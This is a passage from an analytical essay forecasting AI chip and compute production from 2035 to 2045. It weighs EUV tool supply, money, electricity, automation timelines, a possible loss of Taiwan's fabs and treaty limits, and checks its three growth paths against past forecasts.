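Readers of the study disputed its relevance to chips. One thought that leading-edge chipmaking would plausibly be the main bottleneck because it is very complex and has long lead times, and that extra money might not scale it up quickly. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so the economy could make up for slow construction by building more plants at once.

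In Binder's method, a delay of L years multiplies the effective cost of a factory by e^(g×L), because the resources tied up in the unfinished factory could have multiplied elsewhere. L is about half the construction time, since builders commit materials gradually. Binder's main estimate assumes an average L of six months for buildings. With g at 0.59 a year, that multiplies their effective cost by about 1.3, while a four-year construction time would multiply a fab's by about 3.3. If fabs are a small enough share of all capital, tripling their cost barely slows the economy.

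The weakness in this argument is that companies must order the fabs in advance. With demand growing 1.38× a year and a four-year wait, fabs started today have to serve a market 3.6 times the present size. Chipmakers and toolmakers have been reluctant to take far smaller risks than this.

The tables also can't show a shortage of lithography tools. They cover American industry in 2017, before any fab used EUV tools in large numbers, and the only maker of those tools is Dutch. Binder acknowledged that a larger sector could hide a chip bottleneck. So the study is good evidence that an automated economy could grow very fast overall, but weak evidence about how soon leading-edge fabs could keep up.

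### The view from inside a fab

An engineer who develops AI systems for a chip fab in the United States was far more cautious. The engineer estimated that AI able to do all computer-based office work at ten times human speed, combined with capable humanoid robots, would raise the growth rate of leading-edge capacity by only 20–30% over two to three years, from SEMI's forecast of 14% a year to about 17–18%. The engineer was 70–80% confident about which bottlenecks matter but called the size of the increase a guess.

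Equipment is the first obstacle. ASML's customers wait 12 to 18 months for an EUV tool, and assembling one and setting it up in a fab takes seven to nine months. Grinding the optics takes time no matter how good the plans are.

Improving yield, the percentage of chips that work, is harder to speed up. A wafer spends months going through thousands of process steps, and a change at step 50 may cause a defect at step 350. Some faults appear only when a fab runs a thousand wafers a day. Engineers therefore have to process real wafers, study the failures, adjust the settings and repeat, which has historically taken leading-edge fabs one or two years. AI would analyse each batch much faster, but it would still have to wait for the fab to finish processing it.

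Robots would add little inside the fab because machines already move and process the wafers. People mostly do maintenance and repair. A robot that fitted the wrong seal to a $300 million tool could cause enormous losses, so fab owners would test robots for months before trusting them with this work.

### Whether the argument holds for ten years

The engineer's conclusion is probably right over two or three years. But most of the obstacles are delays, which postpone growth without lowering the rate that follows. If AI-run factories need five years to make the first extra tools and install them in the first extra fabs, chip output will hardly change in the first three years, whether it later grows 1.15× or 1.8× a year.

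Even if the 20–30% increase lasted a decade, it would make only a modest difference. Capacity growing 17–18% a year increases about fivefold in ten years, compared with 3.7-fold at 14%. Automation would matter more only if it raised the growth rate of toolmaking, because chip output eventually grows at the same rate as toolmaking.

The engineer said this view would change if, for example, ASML went from making 65 EUV tools a year to more than 200 within two years. ASML plans to make about 110 in 2028, with ordinary workers and mostly existing buildings. That is well short of 200, but the planned 1.7-fold rise in two years suggests that better organisation can ease much of the tool shortage.

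Yield learning looks like the most durable obstacle, because it has to start again with each new process. In a 2025 podcast, Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, and its head of data, Yafah Edelman, discussed the same problem for robots and disagreed about how far cheap AI labour could speed up physical experiments. Edelman thought a rich AI company could run a million experiments at once, which might teach it as much as six or seven successive rounds. Sevilla expected progress to depend on building a machine, watching operators use it and improving the next version.

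In a fab, the parallel approach reduces production, since every test wafer uses machine time that could go to a wafer for sale. But the industry can also increase compute by copying a process that already works. A second or tenth fab on a mature process should need much less yield learning than the first, so the obstacle slows gains in compute per wafer more than it slows growth in wafer production.

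The labour needed to make the tools is small by the standards of an automated economy. At today's labour per tool, making mirrors for 5,100 EUV tools a year would take almost 80,000 people, or about 20,000 robots at Binder's ratio of four workers to a robot. Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* estimates that the supply of high-precision reducers, the gears in a robot's joints, limits humanoid production to about 500,000 a year, roughly 30 times current output. That implies current output of about 17,000 a year, so building the 20,000 robots would take little more than a year at today's rate.

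Robots' limited skill, rather than their number, is therefore a good reason to expect slow growth in toolmaking. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, notes that companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, but that the robots aren't very useful yet. Cotra thinks their control software is a bigger problem than their bodies, as it was for self-driving cars. If so, robots could improve quickly once AI does, though polishing a mirror for an EUV tool would still be among the last jobs they learned.

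Binder argues that a few jobs that still needed humans wouldn't matter much, because workers freed from everything else could do them. If humans still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This argument holds for tasks that most people can learn in a few months. It is weaker for the optics in an EUV tool, which take years of experience to make, and a shortage of a few thousand specialists could limit the output of the whole industry.

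### When such AI might arrive

For compute production from 2035 to 2045, when automation arrives matters about as much as how strong it is. Forecasts made in late 2026 put its arrival anywhere from within two years to 2040 or later.

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts earlier several times this year. It tracks a milestone called the Automated Coder, an AI so good at coding that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. According to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* moved the dates slightly earlier again.

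The November change was much larger. All the forecasters behind that update now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate that month, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation, and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. This is also a large change from 2025, when Erdil and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discussed a wait of about 30 years for AI that could do every remote job. Forecasters on both sides have moved their dates earlier, which is some reason to expect automation sooner, but the size of the revisions also shows that no single date is reliable.

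Sevilla and Edelman's conversation falls between the two and gives more detail about the 2030s. They described the most likely course of events as they saw it:

- **To 2030:** companies keep expanding compute quickly.
- **2034–2035:** AI can do every cognitive task as cheaply as a person, and the economy grows about 10% a year.
- **About 2038:** a robot workforce numbers in the hundreds of millions or more.
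- **By 2040:** growth is too fast for them to forecast.

Sevilla expected the economy to need robots before it could grow 30% a year, because only about 30% of American working time is spent on tasks that people can do remotely. Edelman was less sure and thought explosive growth might come before robots mattered. Edelman also sketched how investors might pay for the robots over about three years, starting with $100 billion for a million robots at $100,000 each, then $1 trillion and then $10 trillion as each step succeeded.

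Sevilla's median dates are later than those in this story, potentially by a decade, because there are more ways for progress to slow than to speed up. The early part of the story has held up so far. The two expected that by 2030 AI would probably have done most of the work of solving a famous problem in mathematics or physics. By August 2026, according to Binder, AI systems had begun to produce original proofs on long-standing open problems. But mathematics needs no factories, so this is weaker evidence for the story's robots in 2038.

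The next table shows what these dates imply for chip output. In it, automation takes effect five years after AI can do nearly all cognitive work, which allows time to build robots, toolmaking plants and fabs. Until then, output grows 1.15× a year. After that, it grows at either Binder's slowest rate or the higher rate of 1.8×.

| AI can do nearly all cognitive work | Chip output speeds up | Average growth 2035–2045, if it then grows 1.38× a year | If it then grows 1.8× a year |
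|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2033 | 1.38× | 1.80× |
| 2035 | 2040 | 1.26× | 1.44× |
| 2040 | 2045 | 1.15× | 1.15× |

If the AI Futures Project is right, 1.3× is too low for the decade. If Sevilla and Edelman's dates are right, it is roughly a middle estimate. If Erdil's median or Sevilla's is right, automation comes too late to affect chip output before 2045. However, Erdil forecasts full automation, which may include physical work, so part of the five-year wait could have passed by his date, and chip output might speed up a few years before 2045.

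The five-year delay is the least certain part of the table. Governments and companies could shorten it by building fabs and robot factories before the AI is ready, or lengthen it by waiting to see the AI work first. *AI 2027* and its successors concentrate on software, where progress can speed up within months, so the speeds they describe are a poor guide to fabs.

### Losing Taiwan's fabs

War could cut chip output faster than any economic slump. TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. In 2019 Taiwan had about 92% of the world's capacity to make logic chips finer than 10 nanometres, according to a 2021 estimate by Boston Consulting Group and the US Semiconductor Industry Association. New fabs in Arizona and elsewhere have since lowered that share, which will probably fall further by 2035.

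To illustrate how long rebuilding might take, suppose fabs have 1,200 EUV tools at the end of 2035 and ASML makes 100 a year. By Patel's figures, about 60% of the tools print logic and the rest print memory, which chipmakers produce mainly outside Taiwan. The table shows the effect of losing all of Taiwan's logic tools at once.

| Taiwan's share of advanced logic in 2035 | Logic output left | EUV tools lost | Years of ASML's output to replace them | World's fleet in 2045 compared with no loss |
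|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | about 220 | 2.2 | 90% |
| 60% | 40% | about 430 | 4.3 | 80% |
| 90% | 10% | about 650 | 6.5 | 71% |

At a 60% share, replacing the tools would take about as long as planning, building and starting up a new leading-edge fab, so output might recover by 2040 or 2041. This is optimistic because TSMC's engineers in Taiwan hold much of the knowledge of how to run these processes, and most of TSMC's packaging plants are there too. New owners of the tools might need years to reach TSMC's yields. A wider war could also hurt neighbouring countries that make memory.

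A blockade would be less damaging if it left the fabs intact. Production would stop for lack of chemicals, spare parts and shipping, and much of it could resume within months of the blockade ending.

The growth rate can mislead after a loss like this because it depends on the starting level. With a 60% share, the fleet would grow from 1,200 tools before the war to about 1,770 in 2045, an average of 1.04× a year instead of 1.06×. But measured from the low point after the war, logic output would grow about 1.14× a year after 2035, faster than without a war, even though total output in 2045 would be a fifth lower.

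A fall in chip production would affect AI companies more slowly than chipmakers. If chips last five years and production had been growing 6% a year, a fall in output to 40% of the previous year's level would shrink the stock in service by about 9% in the first year. Owners could limit that decline by keeping old chips running longer.

Countries can lower the risk by building fabs elsewhere, but not quickly. *Chip Production Policy Won't Matter as Much as You'd Think* points out that policies for building fabs affect the next decade, not the years before 2028. Fabs that governments pay for now could substantially change the 2035 share in the table.

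### Agreed limits on AI and on chips

Governments could also limit production on purpose. The most detailed recent plan for slowing AI, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction", so its dates are not the group's forecast.

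Buteau's *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan, Not a Forecast* describes Plan A as a case for governing AI through a treaty on compute instead of voluntary promises by companies. Readers who discussed the plan with its writers noted that it keeps adding data centres while holding back improvements in algorithms, so most AI progress comes from more compute. Under Plan A, chip output could therefore grow about as fast in the 2030s as it would with no agreement, at least until automation began to speed up production elsewhere.

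Plan A includes some limits on ordinary chips, because a developer might evade the treaty by building a hidden cluster out of consumer hardware. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, these limits would apply if consumer production seemed likely to reach about twice its current level. Governments could then cap output and let makers trade permits, or require chips that can't train AI. A cap would leave more wafers for the AI chips that the treaty monitors.

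Some readers wanted the opposite arrangement. One proposed "Plan A*", in which governments let research on algorithms continue but slow it by restricting the supply of compute, and guessed that this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. The AI Futures Project describes a stricter alternative, Plan S, and says it might even be better than Plan A. Its critics see Plan S as a way to gain more than 25 years. Another suggestion is to dismantle the leading-edge supply chain. Supporters of this idea think governments could detect new fabs more easily than secret research.

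Limits on equipment would matter most for growth after 2035. Under Article VI, *AI Chip Production Monitoring*, of a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, inspectors would monitor chip production and key inputs such as EUV tools. Sales of AI chips between member countries would normally be approved, but sales of chipmaking equipment would not have the same presumption. The stated reason is that a chip lasts only a few years, while a fab can make chips for many more, even after its country has left the treaty.

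If ASML delivered no new EUV tools after 2035 but kept speeding up the old ones by 1.05× a year, chip output would grow roughly 1.6-fold by 2045. With 100 new tools a year, it would grow about threefold. Compute would grow more than chip output in either case, because better chips would still raise compute per wafer 1.15–1.2× a year. Under the freeze on new tools, annual compute production would rise roughly 1.21–1.26× a year, or seven- to tenfold over the decade. A treaty meant to hold compute constant would also have to limit chip designs or shut down working fabs.

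Binder doubts that countries could hold back an automated economy by agreement. If the United States gave up robots and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. If output doubled every year, a two-year lead would mean four times the production. Leading-edge chips are easier to control than robots because one company makes every EUV tool. Controlling them would become harder if China began mass-producing its own EUV tools. Patel estimates that this could happen around 2035–2037, when limits on equipment would start to matter most.

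## Building a forecast to 2045 and checking it against precedent

A forecast of compute production from 2035 to 2045 needs two growth rates, one for chip output and one for hardware efficiency. The evidence on tools, money, electricity and chip design supports about 1.1–1.2× a year for chip output and 1.15–1.2× for efficiency, as long as people still build the fabs.

### Three paths from the same start

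The three paths below span that range. Each begins with 75 gigawatts of new AI chips in 2031 and grows at a constant rate until 2045, with power per unit of silicon unchanged.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in chip output | 1.08× a year | 1.2× a year | 1.3× a year |
| Growth in efficiency | 1.1× a year | 1.2× a year | 1.2× a year |
| Growth in compute produced | 1.19× a year | 1.44× a year | 1.56× a year |
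| Gain in yearly compute, 2035–2045 | about 6 times | about 38 times | about 85 times |
| New chips in 2035 | 102 GW | 156 GW | 214 GW |
| New chips in 2045 | 220 GW | 960 GW | 2,950 GW |

The middle path is somewhat optimistic for a central case because it uses the top of both ranges. The midpoints, 1.15× for output and 1.175× for efficiency, give growth of about 1.35× a year, or 20-fold in ten years. The high path uses the 1.3× figure from the LessWrong exchange. The low path pairs slow output with slow efficiency because a slump would probably cut both chip orders and the research budgets that depend on them.

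Small changes in efficiency growth matter a lot over ten years. If efficiency on the middle path grew 1.1× a year instead of 1.2×, compute would grow 16-fold instead of 38-fold.

The next table shows what each path requires in 2045 if EUV tools get 5% faster each year and chips last five years.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| New EUV tools a year | 100 or fewer | about 420 | about 1,540 |
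| AI's share of all EUV capacity | 17% | 39% | 53% |
| Fall in cost per gigawatt from 2031 | 5% a year | 10% a year | 10% a year |
| Spending on AI data centres | about 3% of world output | about 6% | about 18% |
| Power for AI chips in service | 28% of today's world electricity use | 100% | 270% |
| Chip design | density grows as imec plans, with no gain from design | density grows as imec plans, design adds 1.1× a year, heat stays manageable | same as middle |

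On the low path, investors stop raising AI spending as a share of the economy, so it stays near its 2031 level of 2.9% of world output. Chip output then grows only as fast as economic growth and falling costs per gigawatt allow. AI's share of EUV capacity would fall from nearly a third in 2031 to a sixth, so the supply of EUV tools wouldn't limit chip output. ASML would probably respond by making fewer tools.

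The middle path could happen without any dramatic change in the economy, but only if the cost of a gigawatt kept falling at the fastest rate consistent with recent trends while ASML and any competitors raised production about 10% a year for 15 years. Power companies would also have to build as much generation for AI as the whole world uses now.

The high path requires little more from chip designers than the middle one, and what it requires from toolmakers is extreme but conceivable over 15 years. The main obstacle is money, since AI data centres alone would take up a share of world output about 70% as large as the share that now goes to all investment.

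### Letting the tightest limit decide

Chip output in any year can't exceed what the scarcest input allows:

**chip output = the smallest of the amounts that tools, money and electricity allow**

The table applies this rule with one set of assumptions for each input:

- **Tools:** ASML makes 100 tools a year after 2030, tools get 1.05× faster each year, and AI can use up to 60% of them.
- **Money:** investors will spend up to 5% of world output, and a gigawatt costs $50 billion in 2031 and 10% less each year after that.
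- **Electricity:** AI can use a third as much electricity as the world does today in 2035, and as much as the whole world does today in 2045.

| New AI chips allowed by | 2035 | 2040 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 260 GW | 475 GW | 785 GW |
| Money | 220 GW | 430 GW | 840 GW |
| Electricity | 290 GW | 500 GW | 860 GW |
| Tightest limit | 220 GW | 430 GW | 785 GW |

Money is the tightest limit on production until about 2040, and tools are the tightest by 2045. The industry's maximum output grows about 1.14× a year over the decade. If the cost of a gigawatt fell only 5% a year, money would be the tightest limit throughout, and maximum output would grow about 1.08× a year, as on the low path.

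Because each limit is uncertain, the combined forecast is lower than any single limit suggests. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that tools allow 1.2× growth, a 40% chance that money does and an 80% chance that electricity does. If these chances were independent, all three would allow it only 16% of the time. But they are linked, because high AI revenue would lead investors to pay for tools and power stations as well as chips. If demand decided everything, the chance would be 40%. The true figure is probably between 16% and 40%, and a forecaster who treats demand as a common cause should expect a wider range of outcomes than one who treats each limit separately.

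The opposite mistake is to count one limit several times. A forecaster might start from 1.3×, subtract separately for tools, a shortage of skilled workers and power, and end up with a number far too low. An assumption of 100 tools a year already accounts for the shortage of skilled workers. The price of a power station is part of the cost of a gigawatt, so the electricity limit should reflect only how fast companies can build power stations.

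The 1.05× allowance for faster tools already accounts for the extra EUV exposures that finer processes need, so subtracting them again from efficiency would count them twice. AI's growing share of the tools should also be counted only once, in the 60% cap.

### How fast other industries have grown

Four other series show how long fast growth in physical production can last. Three are from the chip industry and one is for solar panels.

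| Series | Period | Average growth | What slowed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels installed each year | 2000–2024 | 1.37× a year | cuts in subsidies, for a year or two at a time |
| EUV tools shipped each year | 2018–2028 (planned) | 1.2× a year | weak investment by chipmakers, 2021–2025 |
| Semiconductor revenue | 2011–2026 | 1.08× a year | repeated gluts |
| Silicon wafer area shipped each year | 2006–2025 | 1.03× a year | recession, gluts and denser chips |

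Silicon wafer area is the closest match to chip output because it measures silicon instead of money or speed. Manufacturers shipped 7,996 million square inches of wafers for semiconductors in 2006, according to EDACafe's *Semiconductor industry posts record-breaking revenues in 2011, says SIA*. SEMI counted 12,973 million in 2025, only 1.6 times as much after 19 years.

Wafer shipments also grew unevenly. SEMI's *Revenues Improve but Remain Well Below 2007 Peak* shows them falling 23% between 2007 and 2009, jumping 40% in 2010 and then staying flat or slightly lower until 2013. SEMI blamed weak memory sales and excess inventories for a 7% fall in 2019. Shipments rose 14% in 2021, according to SEMI's *Worldwide Silicon Wafer Shipments and Revenue Set New Records in 2021* (2022), but in 2025 they were still 8% below their 2021 level. The fastest growth over any ten years since 2006 was 1.06×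 a year, from 2009 to 2019, and that period began at the bottom of a recession.

For most of this period chipmakers didn't need much more silicon, because they could fit more transistors into the same area. Density is now improving more slowly, so more of the growth in computing has to come from using more silicon. SEMI reported that silicon shipments in the third quarter of 2026 were 13.4% higher than a year earlier, helped by AI and a recovery in industrial demand.

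The three paths would need very different amounts of silicon. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of AI chips takes about 231,000 wafers, or about 25 million square inches, with three-quarters of the wafers used for memory. The next table assumes that all other chips keep using as much silicon as the whole industry did in 2025.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon for AI chips in 2045, compared with all wafers shipped in 2025 | 0.4 times | 1.9 times | 5.8 times |
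| Growth in total wafer area, 2035–2045 | 1.02× a year | 1.08× a year | 1.17× a year |

The low path needs growth well within what the industry has achieved before. The middle path would need total wafer area to grow faster over ten years than it has in any decade since 2006, and the high path would need it to grow nearly three times as fast as in the best of those decades. Bare wafers are cheap, with sales of only $11.4 billion in 2025, so AI companies could easily pay for new wafer plants. The required growth is more worrying for the memory and logic fabs that would have to process the wafers.

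**Semiconductor revenue.** Companies sold about $300 billion of chips in 2011. TechNews' *SEMI：2030 年全球半導體產值有望達 1.5 兆美元* (2026) reports that SEMI expects sales to pass $1 trillion in 2026, four years earlier than it had forecast, and to reach $1.5 trillion in 2030. Sales would then have grown 1.08× a year from 2011 to 2026 and 1.11× a year from 2026 to 2030. Revenue is a poor guide to output during a shortage, because higher prices raise it even if companies make no more chips.

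**EUV tools.** ASML's shipments of EUV tools grew about 1.3× a year from 2018 to 2021, from 18 to 42. They then barely grew for four years, to 44 standard tools in 2025, as chipmakers cut investment after the pandemic boom. ASML now plans about 110 for 2028, which would require growth of nearly 1.4× a year. Growth over the whole decade would then average about 1.2× a year, with a four-year pause between two bursts. If tool production followed the same pattern after 2030, tool supply would not rule out the middle path.

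Forecasts suggest that the present burst of growth will also fade. In July SEMI expected sales of wafer-processing equipment to grow 23% in 2026, 22% in 2027 and 14% in 2028. By October it expected spending on building 300-millimetre fabs to grow 33% in 2027 but only 8% in 2028, according to ITHome's *SEMI 预测：全球 300mm 晶圆厂设备投资 2029 年将达 2270 亿美元* (2026). The number of new fab projects started would fall from 26 in 2026 to 18 in 2027. Such forecasts are often too low in a boom, and SEMI had already raised its equipment forecast substantially since the end of 2025.

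**Solar panels.** Solar power is the only case here in which growth averaged above 1.3× a year for decades. Builders installed about 0.3 gigawatts of panels in 2000, 17 in 2010, 140 in 2020 and 600 in 2024. Installations grew 1.5× a year in the first decade, about 1.24× in the second and 1.4× from 2020 to 2024. Growth paused around 2012, when Germany and Italy cut subsidies, and again in 2018 after China did the same, but each time other countries soon installed enough to offset the decline.

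Falling prices explain much of this record. Panels cost about $5 a watt in 2000 and around 10 cents in 2024, a fall of roughly 15% a year. Installations grew 2,000-fold while spending on panels grew about 40-fold, or 1.17× a year. If a gigawatt of AI chips costs $30 billion in 2031, the cost per gigawatt must fall at the same 15% a year to keep spending on the high path within 5% of world output.

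### Which precedent AI chips resemble

AI chips today resemble solar panels in their early years. Both started from a small base, took capacity and customers from established industries, and became cheaper every year per unit of service. Several differences will matter more after 2035.

Solar panels were still a small expense after 24 years of growth. Buyers spent around $60 billion on them in 2024, about 0.05% of world output, while the AI paths start at 2.9% in 2031. Solar also got cheaper mainly because factories learned to make each square metre of panel for less, whereas AI compute has become cheaper mostly because each square millimetre of silicon does more computation, and the cost of the silicon itself isn't falling much.

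The suppliers also differ. Dozens of companies make solar panels, mostly in China, and they kept building factories through several gluts even when this caused many of them to lose money. ASML and TSMC have far fewer competitors and have been careful to avoid overbuilding.

By 2035, AI chip production will probably grow more like the EUV series, with a few years of rapid expansion followed by pauses while customers wait to see what their investments earn. That pattern supports average growth of 1.1–1.2× a year. Solar would become a better comparison if China learned to mass-produce its own EUV tools and then built fabs the way it built panel factories, accepting low profits to gain market share.

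### Published figures for the years after 2030

Few forecasters have published numbers for the 2030s and beyond. In *Dr. Strange-AI-Guys, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, G. Dan Hutcheson, vice chair of the chip-industry analysis firm TechInsights, guessed that the chip market would grow 15–25% a year through 2035. He thinks the industry's usual 6–9% is now too low.

The 15–25% figure describes revenue from all chips, and Hutcheson says rising prices are now the main driver of growth, so it is weaker support for a path between the middle and high ones than it first appears. In constant dollars, the market for integrated circuits is growing only 11% a year, which is closer to the low path. Hutcheson expects power supplies and the electricity grid to be the main difficulty by then, and is less worried about inventories.

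The guess is also hard to extend past 2035. If chip revenue grew 15–25% a year from $1 trillion in 2026, it would reach $3.5–7.5 trillion in 2035, or 2.5–5% of world output. Hutcheson writes that integrated circuits had long stayed below 0.3%, because buyers got most of the benefits of Moore's law for free. Chips could take a much larger share of the economy over one decade, but repeating that increase in the next would be far harder.

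These revenue forecasts cast some doubt on the shared starting point of 75 gigawatts in 2031. Chips are 60–70% of the cost of a data centre, so the chips for that much capacity would cost $2.3–2.6 trillion at today's prices, or about $1.5 trillion if data centres cost $30 billion per gigawatt. SEMI expects the whole industry to sell $1.5 trillion of chips in 2030, including those in phones and cars. If SEMI is right, 75 gigawatts is too high. Starting at 40 gigawatts would cut every gigawatt figure in the paths by almost half, which would make the money and electricity easier to find, but the proportional gains over ten years would be the same.

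*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) gives five scenarios for the world's AI compute to 2050. Derek Shiller, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, wanted to know how many AI systems with traits such as agency and personality the world's chips could run. The scenarios assume different limits on chip spending and different dates at which compute per dollar stops improving.

| Scenario | Highest yearly spending on AI chips | Compute in service, 2035 (10^24 operations a second) | Compute in service, 2045 | Gain, 2035–2045 |
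|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly conservative | about $100 billion | 0.1 | 0.1 | none |
| Rather conservative | about $300 billion | 0.8 | 1.9 | 2.3 times |
| Moderate | about $1 trillion | 7.5 | 31 | 4.2 times |
| Rather optimistic | about $2.5 trillion | 19 | 349 | 18 times |
| Highly optimistic | about $5 trillion | 27 | 2,370 | 87 times |

The scenarios already differ 270-fold in 2035. Shiller advises readers not to put much weight on any one scenario and to treat the whole set as a lower bound because it leaves out AI speeding up hardware research.

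Spending on AI chips has overtaken the two conservative scenarios. Epoch AI expected AI capital spending of nearly $1 trillion in 2026, which implies more than $600 billion on chips. The moderate scenario doesn't reach $1 trillion of chip spending until 2032, a level that buyers will pass much sooner on current trends. Part of the gap comes from Shiller's starting point of about $100 billion for 2025, a year in which Nvidia alone took in more than $150 billion. Shiller's chip count was more accurate. It was equivalent to 5 million Blackwells a year, close to what Epoch AI's figure of 13–14 million H100e implies.

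Each of the three paths grows at a steady rate from 2031 and chips last five years, so the stock of chips grows by the same factor as yearly production. The gains can therefore be compared directly. The low path's sixfold gain is a little above that of Shiller's moderate scenario, and the middle path's 38-fold gain is between those of the two optimistic scenarios.

The high path's 85-fold gain almost equals the 87-fold gain in Shiller's highly optimistic scenario. In Shiller's scenario, compute per dollar doubles every two years until about 2041, or 1.41× a year, and chip spending levels off at $5 trillion. The high path has much slower gains in efficiency and makes up the difference with more silicon, at a cost of about $34 trillion in 2045 for chips and data centres. Neither is likely, since Shiller's scenario needs hardware to improve faster than imec's plans allow, and the high path needs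 more money than investors are likely to have.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Comparing earlier forecasts with what happened can show which way a new forecast is likely to be wrong. The most relevant is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", which estimated when developers could afford enough compute to train transformative AI. Like any forecast of chip production to 2045, it had to project both spending and the price of compute decades ahead.

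Cotra assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that spending would then double about every two years. Growth in spending would slow as it approached 1% of the largest economy's output, then match that economy's growth of 3% a year. The price of compute would halve every 2.5 years, a 1.32× improvement each year.

Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares these figures with forecasts from a 2022 tournament on existential risk. Its participants included superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting geopolitical events. Their median forecast for the cost of the largest training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, and Cotra's figure for a year later was nearly 30 times as large. They also expected spending to double only every 8.4 years and the price of compute to halve every 4.1 years.

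The superforecasters' spending forecast for 2024 was too low. In a follow-up, *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, Hadshar cited an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train in 2022, so developers had passed the forecast in the year it was made. Cotra's early numbers were too high, putting spending at $20 million at the end of 2020, when GPT-3 had cost $4.6 million. Hadshar still judged Cotra closer to the truth on spending and prices, and superforecasters closer on algorithms.

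The Astral Codex Ten essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* agrees that Cotra came close on the growth of spending and prices, and credits the report with more or less predicting the data-centre boom. The report's main error was its estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra expected researchers to improve training efficiency by about 30% a year, and the real figure was about 200%. Cotra had written that this part of the model had received the least attention.

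*Takeoff speeds update* found a similar gap in a later model by Tom Davidson that built on Cotra's. Effective compute, which combines hardware with better algorithms, grew about 12× a year, compared with roughly 2.5× in the model. Algorithms account for a little over half of that gap on a logarithmic scale. The rest came from compute, partly because developers trained models for longer, which neither forecast included.

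Cotra's 2020 forecast of computation per dollar had a good growth rate but started too low. It assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 operations in 2025. Two years later, Cotra raised this almost tenfold because a newer Nvidia chip was two to three times better than the one in the original forecast, big companies paid a half to a third of the rental price, and developers were using more of each chip's rated speed. The discounts and the better use of chips were one-time gains, so extrapolating them would have made the forecast too high.

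| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SEMI, 2010: wafer area in 2012 | 10,168 million square inches | 9,031 million |
| Cotra, 2020: operations per dollar in 2025 | 4 × 10^17 | about 4 × 10^18 by 2023 |
| Superforecasters, 2022: largest training run by end of 2024 | $35 million | $50 million in 2022 |
| ASML, 2022: yearly EUV capacity by 2025–2026 | 90 tools | 44 shipped in 2025, about 65 planned for 2026 |
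| Dean, 2025: compute produced in 2025 | 11 million H100e | 13–14 million |
| SEMI, 2025: wafer area in 2028 | 15,485 million square inches | already about 15,000 million a year in the third quarter of 2026 |

The first figure in the table comes from Silicon Semiconductor's *Silicon wafer shipments*, and the last forecast comes from SEMI. SEMI's 2010 forecast was made during a rapid recovery and was 13% too high two years later. Its 2025 forecast followed a slump and now looks too low. Industry forecasters seem to extend recent trends, so they tend to forecast too high during a recovery and too low after a slump.

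Forecasts of AI itself have mostly been too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies were already at $100 billion in July.

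The errors were much larger in mathematics. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated, computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one, which made them too low when the new trend continued. Someone forecasting chips in 2026 could make the same mistake by assuming too quickly that growth will return to its long-run average. But Todd's test covered 18 months, in which spare wafer capacity and rising budgets could sustain a trend. Over 15 years, the spare capacity and the room to raise budgets run out, and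 a forecast halfway between the trends may well be too high.

Todd also found errors in the other direction. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out too high, and AI progress has been 70–90% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario. Most forecasters were right that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

Todd's results are strong evidence that demand and AI capabilities could exceed expectations, but much weaker evidence that toolmakers will. ASML's 90-tool target and SEMI's 2010 forecast were both too optimistic about physical expansion. A forecaster should therefore raise estimates of what buyers would pay for AI compute, and of the chance that AI automates chipmaking, by more than estimates of what ordinary factories can build.

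### Putting odds on the paths

If people are still doing the work, reasonable odds are 45% for an outcome closest to the low path, 45% for the middle one and 10% for the high one. The dividing line between low and middle is compute growth of about 1.3× a year, and between middle and high it is about 1.5×.

The high path gets only 10% because it needs costs to fall as solar power's did, a much faster-growing economy, or investors willing to spend far more than 5% of world output. The low path gets as much weight as the middle one because it only requires AI's share of the economy to stop rising, and because it also covers wars, treaties and long slumps. It would deserve more than half the weight if forecasters didn't have a record of underestimating AI.

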